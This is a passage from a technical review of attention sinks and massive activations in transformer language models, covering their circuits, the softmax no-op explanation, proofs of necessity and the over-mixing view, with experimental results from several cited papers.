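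They also overwrote channel 894 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences. At the channel's natural value of about 8.8, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer. At values of −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the share dropped to about 46%. However, the share stayed near 89% at all values above −2.5, including those typical of ordinary tokens. A high value in this channel can trigger massive activations, but the first token in real text remains a sink without one, so other channels must contribute.

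### The residual stream carries massive activations until late blocks cancel them

In LLaMA2-7B, the fourth of 64 blocks, the second layer's feed-forward block, writes the massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that the 62nd block cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, the 14th block writes them and the 70th and 72nd cancel them. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels.

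In LLaMA2-7B, the canceling block has the same kind of quadratic amplifier as the writing block, and no other block does. The canceling block can work with nearly fixed weights because the massive activations are nearly the same in every text. In some other models, attention blocks help cancel them.

Cancelling the massive activations probably matters for the model's prediction at the first token. If they were still present at the final normalization, they would dominate the vector, and the model would predict nearly the same second token whatever the first one was.

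No block in the middle cancels the massive activations earlier. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is because these blocks write to the massive channels but barely read from them, so they do not respond to the large values. The paper studies three LLaMA models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters and Qwen3-1.7B. It counts a channel as massive if its value ever exceeded five times the median, a much looser definition than usual.

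They measured how much weight each matrix gives to a channel with the score

1 / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the channel's squared weight divided by the average over all channels. A score of 0.5 means average weight, and a score of 1 means that the matrix ignores the channel. For each channel they took the highest score in any layer. The typical score of a massive channel was 0.70 to 0.78 in the value matrices, 0.63 to 0.66 in the query matrices, and 0.59 to 0.66 in the gate and up matrices. In the matrices that write to the stream, it was about 0.5.

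Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this "read-blindness", which is a rather strong term. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a third of the average squared weight, or a bit more than half the usual response, so the matrix still responds strongly to a channel whose value is a hundred times larger than the others. But nearly every massive channel scored higher in these matrices than nearly every other channel.

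The key matrices are the exception, scoring only 0.53 to 0.59. We would expect this if the massive channels produce sinks, because the key has to respond to those channels for the token to attract attention, while the value has to stay small for the head to add little.

They suggest that reduced reading precedes amplification in the causal chain, because it appeared first during training. They also trained a model whose value matrix could not ignore any direction. The massive activations shrank but did not disappear, and other matrices read the massive channels less instead. Perplexity barely changed, at 14.24 compared with 14.21.

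The quadratic amplifier explains how one block produces values in the thousands, and reduced reading explains why the next few dozen blocks leave those values unchanged, so the two explanations don't really conflict.

### Normalization makes these tokens nearly identical

Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels, with a value of 3,000 in one channel and values near 1 or −1 in the rest. Its length is

√(3,000² + 4,095 × 1²) ≈ 3,000.7

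RMSNorm multiplies the vector by √4,096, or 64, and divides it by this length. The large channel becomes 64 × 3,000 / 3,000.7, or just under 64, and the others become about 0.02. No channel can exceed 64 after normalization, because no channel's magnitude can exceed the vector's length. Raising the massive activation from 3,000 to 30,000 would increase its normalized value by less than 0.02.

Now take a second token with the same value of 3,000 but the opposite sign in each of the other 4,095 channels. Without the large channel, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of −1. With it, their similarity is

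(3,000² − 4,095) / (3,000² + 4,095) ≈ 0.999

Everything that distinguished the two tokens is still in the residual stream, but in the normalized copy it is tiny.

Li and colleagues measured the first token's normalized vector in LLaMA2-7B right after the massive activations appear. Channel 2533 had a value of 1.2568, about 263 times the average magnitude of 0.0048 across channels. This ratio matters more than the absolute size, which is far below 64 mainly because of RMSNorm's learned gain.

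Sun and colleagues compared different tokens with massive activations in the same model. The tokens' vectors varied before the amplifying block but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. Peng and colleagues found the same convergence in LLaMA-3.1-8B without a BOS token, so it did not happen simply because all texts started with the same token.

### A constant key matches most queries

If only one channel of the normalized vector is large, the key is approximately that channel's value times one column of the head's key matrix. If two or three channels are large, the key is approximately a combination of two or three columns in nearly fixed proportions. Either way, the head gets almost the same key in every text. Sun and colleagues found that these keys typically occupy only one or two of each head's 128 dimensions.

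For a head to become a sink head, its queries must score the constant key higher than ordinary keys. Sun and colleagues compared a sink head with another head and found that, in the sink head, ordinary tokens' queries lay closer to the constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In the other head, the queries were about equally far from both. Massive activations therefore make a sink easy to form, but each head's query matrix determines whether one forms.

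Li and colleagues examined the heads in the third layer of LLaMA2-7B, the first layer to receive the massive activations. In some heads, the constant key points nearly along the direction in which the query matrix produces its largest outputs. In these heads, almost every token's query has a positive dot product with the key.

This account also predicts that larger heads should have more sinks, because they have more room to keep the constant key apart from ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models that split the same total number of dimensions into different numbers of heads. The sink ratio was 11% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions each, 46% with 32 heads of 128, and 52% with 16 heads of 256.

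Massive activations are not the only way to get a constant key, since some models trained with different normalization have sinks without them.

### Which tokens develop massive activations

Massive activations at the first position seem to depend on the position rather than on which token occupies it. Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position, one at a time, in seven LLaMA and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings had hardly changed from their random initial values.

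Periods and newlines can also develop massive activations when they appear later in a text. Sun and colleagues explain this by the learned gain in RMSNorm. The starting vectors of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the gain vector, so they come out of the first normalization steps unusually large. In several early heads, the token then attends mostly to itself, whatever comes before it, so its value passes through almost unmixed with those of other tokens, as it would if the token came first.

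This fits the forced self-attention experiments, but Sun and colleagues support it with observations rather than an intervention on periods or newlines. By itself, it also does not explain why only the first period or newline in a text has massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether their explanation extends to sinks that form naturally in the middle of a text.

### GPT-2 uses a different circuit

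Unlike LLaMA, GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's starting vector, and each of its heads adds a constant, called the query bias, to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows that both help create the sink in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

Let *q* be the query before the bias *b* is added, and *kⱼ* the key of token *j*. Their score, before scaling, is

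(*q* + *b*) · *kⱼ* = *q* · *kⱼ* + *b* · *kⱼ*

The second term, *b* · *kⱼ*, is the same for every query, so a token whose key aligns with *b* gets a higher score from every position. In GPT-2, the first layer's feed-forward block turns the first position vector into one with very large values in channels 138, 378 and 447. These channels contribute the most to *b* · *kⱼ* in most later layers.

Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part at a time on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from movie reviews, math problems and code. They measured how much attention the second half of each text gave to the first token in layers 4 to 11.

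| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Query bias set to zero | 25.1% |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 1.7% |
| First position's processed signal swapped with another's | 3.5% |
| Same swap with the unprocessed position vectors | 55.7% |
| First token's own starting vector set to zero | 56.1% |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 28.3% |
| Key weights for the three large channels set to zero | 36.7% |
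| Key weights for three random channels set to zero | 56.3% |

The sink requires the first position vector as processed by the feed-forward block, which the two swaps at that block's output show most clearly. It does not depend on which word comes first. Removing the query bias or the three channels still leaves a considerable sink, so GPT-2 must have other ways of directing attention to the first token. The circuit also fits the finding by Gu and colleagues that a large GPT-2 keeps its sink on a text of identical tokens, since the position vectors still differ.

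Transformers in general don't need any of these parts to form sinks. LLaMA models have no query bias, and earlier researchers found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks and in others without positional encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks form through different circuits in different architectures, so a fix that removes one component may fail in another model, or the sink may form another way during training.

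A first token can also become a sink without the quadratic amplifier. Sun and colleagues trained one model with a linear feed-forward block and another with attention blocks only. Both had sink ratios above the standard model's 46%. Their largest activations were 688 and 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard model, and these activations built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

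In both GPT-2 and LLaMA models, an early feed-forward block writes a few very large values at the first position, and later heads attend to the resulting key. GPT-2 identifies the first position by its position vector, while LLaMA models rely on the causal mask.

### When the circuit forms

LLaMA models have a sink right away if the input starts with BOS, but otherwise they need about two layers to identify the first token from its position alone and amplify it. Peng and colleagues showed this by removing BOS. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this lowered the sink ratio over all layers from 90% to 79%, but from the third layer on, the ratio was 92% with BOS and 91% without.

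In Mistral-7B, the ratio fell from 87% to 2% without BOS and did not recover in later layers, but the model's loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop in the ratio to sliding-window attention. The first token falls outside the window during training, so the model is less likely to develop a sink based on position. They do not test this by training models that differ only in whether they use a window, but it would explain why Mistral is the weak case in Kiya and colleagues' experiments.

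The circuit can also be deeper in the network. In Qwen3-4B, the sink becomes prominent only around layer 7, where the length of the first token's vector also jumps. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the emergence of that model's massive activations to a single layer. There, the first token begins to stand out at the output of RMSNorm, and the feed-forward block then amplifies the difference.

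A fixed token near the start of every training text can also replace the first token as the sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes models trained with the same mask token inserted at a fixed position. When the mask token was at position 2, it drew the attention that the first token would otherwise have received. The first token was the sink again when the mask token was inserted at about position 16 or later. Earlier positions cannot attend to a token placed that late, which may be why it makes a poor replacement.

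The first-position circuit takes a while to develop during training. Peng and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion parameters with and without BOS. After 20 billion tokens, the sink ratio was 36% with BOS and 10% without it. After 100 billion tokens, it was 77% with BOS and 80% without it.

They suggest that the delay comes from a conflict at the first position. The model has to predict the second token from the first token's vector, so that vector must retain information about the first token, but a good sink has the same vector in every text. When the first token is BOS, the prediction is the same for every text, so the conflict is smaller.

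To test this, they stopped training the models to make a prediction at BOS. After 20 billion tokens, this raised the sink ratio from 33% to 57% at the highest of three learning rates, but lowered it from 54% to 51% and from 68% to 55% at the other two. These results weakly support the idea that the prediction slows the sink's formation.

Peng and colleagues got better results with a more direct method. They reserved 16 channels for the first token and set them to zero at all other tokens, so the model did not have to compute which token came first. After 20 billion training tokens, the sink ratio was 71% to 77%, and average accuracy on six benchmarks was about 2 points higher than in the ordinary model. They take this as evidence that forming a sink early helps training. However, a model with gated attention and almost no sink gained about as much, and the advantage of the reserved channels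 was gone after 100 billion tokens.

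## The view that sinks are leftovers of softmax

According to one widespread view, attention sinks exist because softmax gives a head no direct way to do nothing. The argument has four steps:

1. At many positions, a head has nothing useful to add to the residual stream.
2. Softmax weights sum to one, so the head must still put all its weight somewhere.
3. The cheapest way to add almost nothing is to put the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.
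4. Training therefore gives some token a value close to zero and a key that most queries match, which makes it a sink.

The second step follows from the softmax formula, but the others need evidence. The third is not obvious, because a head could also spread its weight evenly and let the values cancel. For example, the average of 100 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of only about 0.1. But values that point partly the same way would not fully cancel, because averaging preserves any component they share. The head could instead make all its values small, but then it could not contribute much where it is useful.

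A sink also lets a head reduce its output by varying amounts. If the sink's value vector is zero and it receives a share *p* of the attention weight, the head's output is 1 − *p* times what it would be without the sink. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* describes the outliers behind sinks as "implicit context-aware scaling factors".

### From doing nothing to large outliers

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, used the no-op argument to explain the outliers that make quantization difficult. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they recorded every value in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 that was more than six standard deviations from the mean. More than 97% of these outliers occurred at separators, periods and commas.

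They then examined the head linked to the channel with the most outliers. It put almost all its attention on separators and punctuation, whose values were small. In some texts it also put some attention on other tokens, and so updated only some positions. A small image transformer showed a similar pattern at background patches, although their values were not as close to zero.

On this view, the outliers arise because a no-op requires a large gap in scores. In the earlier example with 101 tokens, a lead of 10 points left the ordinary tokens together with less than half a percent of the weight, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 2.3 points. Normalization limits how far a token can stand out, so the feed-forward block of the previous layer has to write a very large value to produce the gap. Because the weights never reach zero, training keeps favoring a wider gap, and Bondarenko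 and colleagues conclude that the outliers grow for as long as training continues.

The last step is the weakest. The need for a gap can explain why a few channels come to dominate the sink token's vector, but once they do, further growth barely widens the gap. In the earlier example with 4,096 channels, raising a massive activation from 3,000 to 30,000 increased its normalized value by less than 0.02.

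Bondarenko and colleagues tested their explanation with a clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1:

clipped weight = clip((*ζ* − *γ*) × *w* + *γ*, 0, 1)

With *ζ* = 1 and *γ* = −0.03, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. When they trained BERT from scratch with this setting, the largest activation in the attention output fell from 735 to 20, and perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. With *ζ* = 1.03 and *γ* = 0, which allows weights of exactly one but not exactly zero, the largest activation was 741. The outliers shrank only when heads could ignore tokens completely, as expected from the argument.

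The result was less clear for OPT, a language model with a causal mask. In the 125-million-parameter version, clipping reduced the largest activation from 340 to 63, but perplexity rose from 15.84 to 16.29. Another measure of outliers, based on how heavy the distribution's tails are, became eleven times worse. The paper gives no explanation for this failure. Gated attention, the paper's other remedy, reduced outliers in all three kinds of model.

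Miller made a similar argument in the essay *Attention Is Off By One* (2023). A head with nothing to add still has to write something, and the essay treats this as a bug in the softmax formula. The correction, which Ecosyste.ms' *Quiet Attention* (a catalog entry for software that implements it) reproduces, adds 1 to the denominator:

weight *wⱼ* = exp(*sⱼ*) / (1 + exp(*s₁*) + … + exp(*sₙ*))

If 100 tokens all have a score of −10, ordinary softmax gives them a total weight of 1, but this version gives them less than 0.005. Because 1 is exp(0), adding it to the denominator has the same effect as adding a token with a score of 0 and a value of zero, which gives every head a built-in sink.

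### Heads that are active in one text and dormant in another

The first step of the argument risks being circular, because we can't infer that a head has nothing to add merely because it attends to a sink. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, avoided this problem by building a task in which it is clear where attention is useful.

Each text in their task starts with BOS, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from Shakespeare's text. But after a trigger, which is *t*, *e* or a space, the next character is a copy of the one just before the trigger. Only the copying requires information from an earlier position.

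They trained a transformer with one layer and one head on this task. At triggers, the head attended to the preceding character. Elsewhere it attended mostly to BOS, which had the smallest value vector of all the tokens. When they zeroed the attention block's output, copying became worse than random guessing, but predictions after ordinary characters were as good as before. So the sink appeared where the head was not needed. Guo and colleagues call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

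The model learned both parts of the task almost completely in the first 1,000 steps, but attention to BOS kept rising and its value kept shrinking long afterwards. Guo and colleagues attribute this to mutual reinforcement. A smaller value makes BOS a better place for unneeded weight, and a larger weight increases the pressure on its value to become harmless. For a simplified version of the model, they prove that if the value is small and constant, the score of BOS after training time *t* is approximately

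½ log *t*

Each additional point of score therefore takes about 7.4 times as much training.

The simplified model also has equally good solutions without a sink. BOS can have any score, as long as its value cancels the other tokens' contribution. This works only because, in the model, the count of each preceding character never changes. In real text the other tokens' contribution varies, so a fixed value cannot cancel it.

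Guo and colleagues also replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to one. The model learned both parts of the task within about 200 steps. Attention to BOS stayed at zero, and the BOS value vector did not shrink.

They then looked for the same behavior in a real language model, LLaMA2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16 (counting from zero) spreads its attention over various tokens in computer code from GitHub, but attends mainly to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Zeroing the head's output made predictions much worse on code and hardly affected them on Wikipedia. This is good evidence for the first step because the change in loss measures the head's usefulness independently of its attention pattern. But it comes from a single head, which they chose because it is easy to understand when that head is active. They report that many other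 heads also switch with context, though often for less obvious reasons.

OLMo-7B's published training checkpoints also fit the account. In layer 24, the sinks' average share of attention rose quickly to between 90% and 100%. Their values shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the gap in scores widened. These measurements come from one short prompt about summer and winter, and Guo and colleagues consider the evidence for logarithmic growth in OLMo inconclusive.

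The same experiments suggest that softmax explains sinks better than it explains very large activations. In a three-layer model, BOS developed an unusually long vector when the model was trained with Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the long vector disappeared but the sink remained. *From Attention to Activation* likewise attributes the first token's dominance to softmax, and large outliers mainly to Adam and similar optimizers.

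### Giving attention somewhere else to go

If a sink only holds unneeded attention, it should disappear when the model has a better place to put that attention. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving each head an extra learned key that belongs to no token, with a value fixed at zero. In their models with about 60 million parameters, the sink ratio at the first token fell from 18% to zero, and the ratio at the extra key was 73%. Validation loss barely changed, at 3.72 with the extra key and 3.73 without it. Adding a learned value without a key left the first token's sink ratio at 17.5%.

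They conclude that a sink token acts as a key bias, a constant that absorbs attention without contributing content. This also fits their measurements in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's key has a smaller norm than other keys but gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries.

They then repeated the test with a longer fixed value for the extra key.

| Length of the extra key's value | Sink ratio at the extra key | Sink ratio at the first token | Validation loss |
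|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |

This is probably the most direct evidence for the third step. As the value grows, attending to the extra key adds more to the residual stream, so it becomes a worse no-op. Attention then moves away from the extra key, and the first token becomes a sink again.

The increase from 18% to 73% suggests that heads use a no-op far more often when one is easily available. But the loss barely changed, so having to make their own no-ops did little harm to the ordinary models.

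For the second step, Gu and colleagues replaced the exponential function in softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1. They trained one model that divided these numbers by their sum, as softmax does, and one that did not. The sink ratio was 30% with the division and 0.4% without it. For the model without the division, they divided by the sum afterwards, only to calculate this ratio. The loss was 3.74 with the division and 3.70 without it. Since the two models differed only in the division, comparing them is a better test of the effect of forcing the weights to sum to one than comparing sigmoid with softmax.

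The result held in models with 1 billion parameters, where the sink ratio was 45% with softmax and 2.5% with the unnormalized sigmoid. The sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher this time, at 3.10 compared with 3.07. Neither the small nor the large sigmoid model had massive activations.

Sinks also depend on whether attention weights can be negative. One of the variants that allowed negative weights had a sink ratio of only 0.2% even with a form of normalization, though its loss was 3.85. A head that can subtract values as well as add them has another way to produce an output of zero. Gu and colleagues therefore say that sinks stem "at least partially" from the way softmax makes each weight depend on the others.

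### A proof that some tasks require a sink

These experiments show that training with softmax tends to produce sinks, but there might be a sink-free solution that training never finds. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that no such solution exists for one kind of task.

Each token in the task is a vector with at least five channels. The first three mark the token as BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The others hold random content, except at BOS, where they are zero. Each sequence contains one trigger at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero. The task imitates heads like the one in LLaMA2-7B, which gather information in some situations and otherwise do nothing. The loss is the largest error at any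 position in any possible sequence.

The first theorem shows that if a single softmax attention layer has low enough loss, then with high probability it puts nearly all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position. More precisely, for any small positive *ε* and *δ*, there is a loss threshold below which, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every non-trigger position gives BOS a weight of at least 1 − *ε*.

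The second theorem extends this to several layers, but with a weaker conclusion. In almost every sequence whose trigger comes after the second position, in at least one layer, at least one non-trigger position after BOS puts nearly all its weight on BOS. The third theorem states that a single layer of ReLU attention can solve the task exactly, with no weight on BOS at any later non-trigger position.

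The idea behind the first proof is that the value matrix has to preserve the content of ordinary tokens, because the model needs it at the trigger. Ordinary tokens therefore can't have values close to zero, and can't serve as a place for unneeded weight. The proof turns this into a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a nearly perfect model often leaves a noticeable weight, say 10%, on an ordinary token at a non-trigger position. The correct output there is zero. By comparing with shorter sequences, in which the token would get at least as much weight, Ran-Milo shows that the token's own contribution must be close to zero. Since its weight is not small, its value must be.
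2. This holds for a whole range of ordinary tokens. Because their content is random, the range contains two tokens, *z* and *z*′, that differ clearly in one content channel and are otherwise identical.
3. Now put each of them between BOS and a trigger *t*. The correct outputs at the trigger are (*z* + *t*)/2 and (*z*′ + *t*)/2, which are clearly different.
4. The model's output at the trigger is a weighted sum of three values. The value of BOS is close to zero, because BOS attends only to itself and must also output zero. The values of *z* and *z*′ are close to zero by the first step. Only the trigger's value remains, so the two outputs can differ noticeably only along that one direction.
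5. With at least two content channels, we can choose *z* and *z*′ so that their difference does not lie along that direction. The model must then make a clear error on at least one of the two sequences, which contradicts the assumption that it is nearly perfect.

The proof works for any attention in which the weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises the weight of another, so it does not depend on the exponential function. A normalized sigmoid meets both conditions, which is consistent with the 30% sink ratio that Gu and colleagues measured. Miller's formula fails the first condition because its weights can all approach zero together.

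Ran-Milo also trained models on sequences of 16 tokens. In 1,000 test sequences, a single softmax layer put almost all its weight on BOS at every non-trigger position. A ReLU layer learned the task about as well with almost no weight on BOS. Its formula helped by dividing the scores by the number of tokens after BOS, since ReLU attention would otherwise compute sums rather than averages. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, most heads became sinks but at least one did not, as the weaker second theorem allows.

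### What the theorems leave open

The theorems apply to models made only of single-head attention layers, without feed-forward blocks or residual connections. They also require the worst-case error to be below some very small, unspecified bound. A language model can tolerate a little noise from a head that should output nothing, so a weaker sink may be enough.

The restriction to one head matters because with two heads, a single softmax layer can solve the task as accurately as we like without a sink at any non-trigger position after BOS. Both heads average the tokens after BOS, but the second head uses the opposite values, so the two outputs cancel. At the trigger, the second head attends to BOS instead, which leaves only the first head's average. This solution still uses a sink, but only at the trigger. Training does not seem to favor it, since every head in Ran-Milo's model with two layers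 of two heads developed an ordinary sink.

The task also makes BOS a convenient sink, because BOS is the only token without random content and the requirement to output zero at the first position forces its value to be close to zero. The theorems therefore do not explain how a language model comes to have such a token when the text starts with an ordinary word. They also do not rule out that sinks serve another purpose, such as limiting over-mixing.

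A sink can be both "provably necessary" and an "artifact of softmax". The first two theorems hold only for attention with normalized weights, and the third gives a model with unnormalized weights that needs no sink. A sink in this task is therefore an artifact in that a change of architecture removes it. It still has a function in a softmax model, because a model that lost its sink and was otherwise unchanged would make errors at the positions where it should output zero.

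Ran-Milo accepts this and notes that sinks do not appear in models with gated attention. Penalizing attention to BOS while keeping softmax may therefore not work well. For tasks like this one, the model would either get worse at doing nothing or form an equivalent sink elsewhere.

### Gradient descent may concentrate attention anyway

Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, attribute sinks to how softmax models learn, whereas the no-op argument attributes them to the function they serve in attention heads. They point out that a head could produce a constant output by spreading its attention over many tokens, so the need for such an output doesn't explain why the attention ends up on one.

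They study a very small model that has one learned score *aᵢ* and one learned value vector for each token. The output is the average of the values, weighted by the softmax of the scores, and training pushes this output in a target direction. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of token *i*, *uᵢ* the extent to which its value points in the target direction, and *ū* the weighted average of all the *uᵢ*. If training takes infinitely small steps (gradient flow), then apart from factors common to all tokens,

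rate of change of *uᵢ* = *wᵢ*

rate of change of *aᵢ* = *wᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *ū*)

Suppose two tokens start with equal weights, and *u* is 1.0 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The average is 0.9, so the first token's score rises and the second's falls. The first token then has more weight, so its value improves faster, which raises its score further. Varre and colleagues call this polarization. They prove that with the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, the weight of the token with the largest initial *u* approaches 1 and all other weights approach 0.

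If every position in a text needs the same output, they all end up attending to the same token, which becomes a sink. Normalization causes this by introducing the subtraction of *ū*. A sigmoid or ReLU applied to each score separately has no such term and did not produce the same polarization in the simulations.

The effect also depends on the loss. With squared error, polarization stops partway because the model quickly reaches its target and training no longer changes it. The proofs also assume that the training signal always points in the target direction. This may not hold in a real transformer, but the effect persisted in simulations that violated the assumption.

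Varre and colleagues tested whether attention concentrates even when the task does not require it. They divided a vocabulary into groups and trained models to identify which group a text's tokens came from. Any single token is enough to identify the group, so any distribution of attention works. But a softmax model with one layer and one head relied on so few tokens that changing one could often reverse its prediction. This weakness gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

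They also compared two existing language models with 7 billion parameters and otherwise matching training setups, one with softmax attention and one with unnormalized sigmoid attention. For each head, they measured the average share of attention that went to the highest-scoring token. The shares were clearly higher in the softmax model. This extends the comparison by Gu and colleagues to larger models, but it measures concentration on any token, including a relevant one, not just on a sink.

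Polarization explains why attention would settle on one token, but it does not fully account for the sinks found in language models. In the small model, the favored token produces the whole output, so its value keeps growing in the target direction, whereas sink tokens in language models have unusually small values. The model by Guo and colleagues predicts a shrinking value, because the head's contribution in that model makes predictions worse and training reduces it. Polarization may therefore help start or strengthen a sink, but the small value is easier to explain if the head has nothing useful to contribute.

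## The view that sinks limit how much tokens mix

The no-op argument explains why a head with nothing to add would use a sink, but not why so many heads would have nothing to add so much of the time. In LLaMA3-8B, for example, 99% of heads are sink heads. One answer is that attention mixes the tokens' vectors, and a deep network mixes them too much unless most of its heads stay nearly inactive. On this view, sinks help the whole network by keeping tokens distinct.

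### How repeated averaging makes tokens alike

In a simplified network without a residual stream or value matrices, each layer replaces a token's vector with a weighted average of vectors. In a text of two tokens, the causal mask leaves the first one unchanged. If the second puts 10% of its weight on the first and 90% on itself, the difference between them shrinks by 10% per layer, and about 0.5% of it is left after 50 layers. Researchers call this loss of differences over-mixing, over-smoothing or rank collapse.

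*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), a review, states that collapse is certain in a network made only of attention layers if there is one token that all others can attend to, directly or through other tokens. With a causal mask, the first token always meets this condition. Softmax contributes to the collapse because its weights never reach zero. Residual connections, normalization and attention restricted to nearby tokens slow it.

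Long texts cause a related problem. If the last token spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, its own vector makes up only a thousandth of the average, so two neighboring tokens near the end get almost the same result. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues connect the two problems in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) by proving that if all the final vectors together lie within a distance Δ/2 of their average, the last two lie within Δ of each other. The converse is false because the last two can be nearly equal while the others remain distinct.

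A sink prevents mixing only because its value vector is close to zero and the residual stream preserves each token's own vector. If neither were true, putting all the second token's attention weight on the first in the two-token example would make their vectors identical after one layer.

### How far a change to one token spreads

Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much token *j*'s final vector changes when token *i*'s starting vector changes slightly. For a model with *L* layers, they prove that

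sensitivity of *j* to *i* ≤ *Cᴸ* × (sum over all paths from *i* to *j* of *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*_L)

*C* is a constant that limits how much any layer can magnify a change. A path is one route that the change can take through the network. In each layer, it either stays at its current token or moves to a later one. For a move, *a* is the attention weight that the later token gives to the earlier one, added up over all heads. For a change that stays where it is, the residual stream adds 1. (The theorem as printed adds 1 divided by the number of heads, but the proof leads to 1.)

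Suppose sinks reduce the links between ordinary tokens from 0.5 to 0.05. The product of three links along a path is then 1,000 times smaller. The extra weight on the first token does not spread changes from later tokens, because the causal mask stops those changes from reaching it. Deeper models and longer texts have more paths, so Barbero and colleagues expect them to need stronger sinks.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on sensitivity, and lowering that limit does not necessarily lower the sensitivity itself. The theorem also assumes fixed attention weights, although changing a word can change which tokens attend to it.

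To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best" in a passage about Shakespeare, which left the number of tokens unchanged, and compared the vectors for the two versions throughout Gemma 7B. When they removed the BOS token, the replacement affected the vectors much more and the attention maps became much smoother. They also asked the model to add up longer and longer lists of numbers. The final vectors were farther from their average with BOS than without it, and the gap widened as the lists grew.

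Both results agree with the theory, but Owen and colleagues found that Gemma 7B barely works without BOS. These experiments therefore compare a working model with a broken one, and smoother attention may be only one of many things that went wrong.

One head in Gemma 7B's first layer shows how the over-mixing view relates to the no-op view. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. In the example Barbero and colleagues give, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head makes a large update in the first case and almost none in the second. They compare this behavior to an if-else statement and to the copying task that Guo and colleagues had studied in a toy model. A head performing a no-op also does no mixing, so the two views describe the same behavior. They give different reasons for why it is useful, and only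 the over-mixing view predicts that sinks should depend on depth and context length.

### Model size, context length and the BOS token

Barbero and colleagues checked the prediction about size in three Llama 3.1 models, using a strict threshold of 0.8 on 170 texts. As predicted, the sink ratio rose with size, from 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers to 73% in the one with 70 billion and 80 layers, and 78% in the one with 405 billion and 126 layers. But the larger models also have many more heads, which may be more specialized and so more often have nothing to add. The no-op argument could therefore explain the trend just as well.

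To test the effect of context length, they trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common with longer texts before leveling off. All the models reached similar losses.

They also varied how the BOS token was used in training, this time with 30 billion tokens per model. Some models could attend to earlier documents in the same training text, while others could attend only within the current document.

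| Training | Test input | Sink ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No BOS | Text | 65% | 2.70 |
| BOS always first | BOS + text | 91% | 2.69 |
| BOS always first | Text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Within documents, no BOS | Text | 28% | 2.67 |
| Within documents, BOS before each | BOS + text | 83% | 2.67 |
| Within documents, BOS before each | Text | 50% | 2.68 |

The first token becomes a sink with or without BOS, as expected if only its position matters. But a model that always had BOS in training depends on it, and removing BOS raises perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900.

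However, the table also shows that the loss hardly depends on how common sinks are. Models that attend only within documents have the same loss at sink ratios of 28% and 83%. If sinks were protecting these models from serious over-mixing, we would expect the model with fewer sinks to do worse. But a model with 120 million parameters may be too shallow for over-mixing to matter.

### Does denser attention make tokens more alike?

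Earlier proofs of over-mixing leave out parts of the transformer that could counteract it. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) includes the residual connection, normalization, and the value and output matrices, but only for a single attention step. It compares tokens that attend only to themselves with tokens that spread their attention evenly.

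Whether mixing makes tokens more alike depends on the head's weights. Suppose, in a simple case, each token's vector consists of a part shared by all tokens and a part of its own, and a head's value and output matrices together multiply a vector by *w*. If each token attends only to itself, the update multiplies both parts by 1 + *w*. If each token spreads its attention evenly over a long text, the tokens' own parts cancel out in the average, so the update multiplies the shared part by 1 + *w* and leaves each token's own part almost unchanged. This makes the tokens more alike when *w* = 0.5, because only the shared part grows, and less alike when *w* = −0.5, because only the shared part shrinks.

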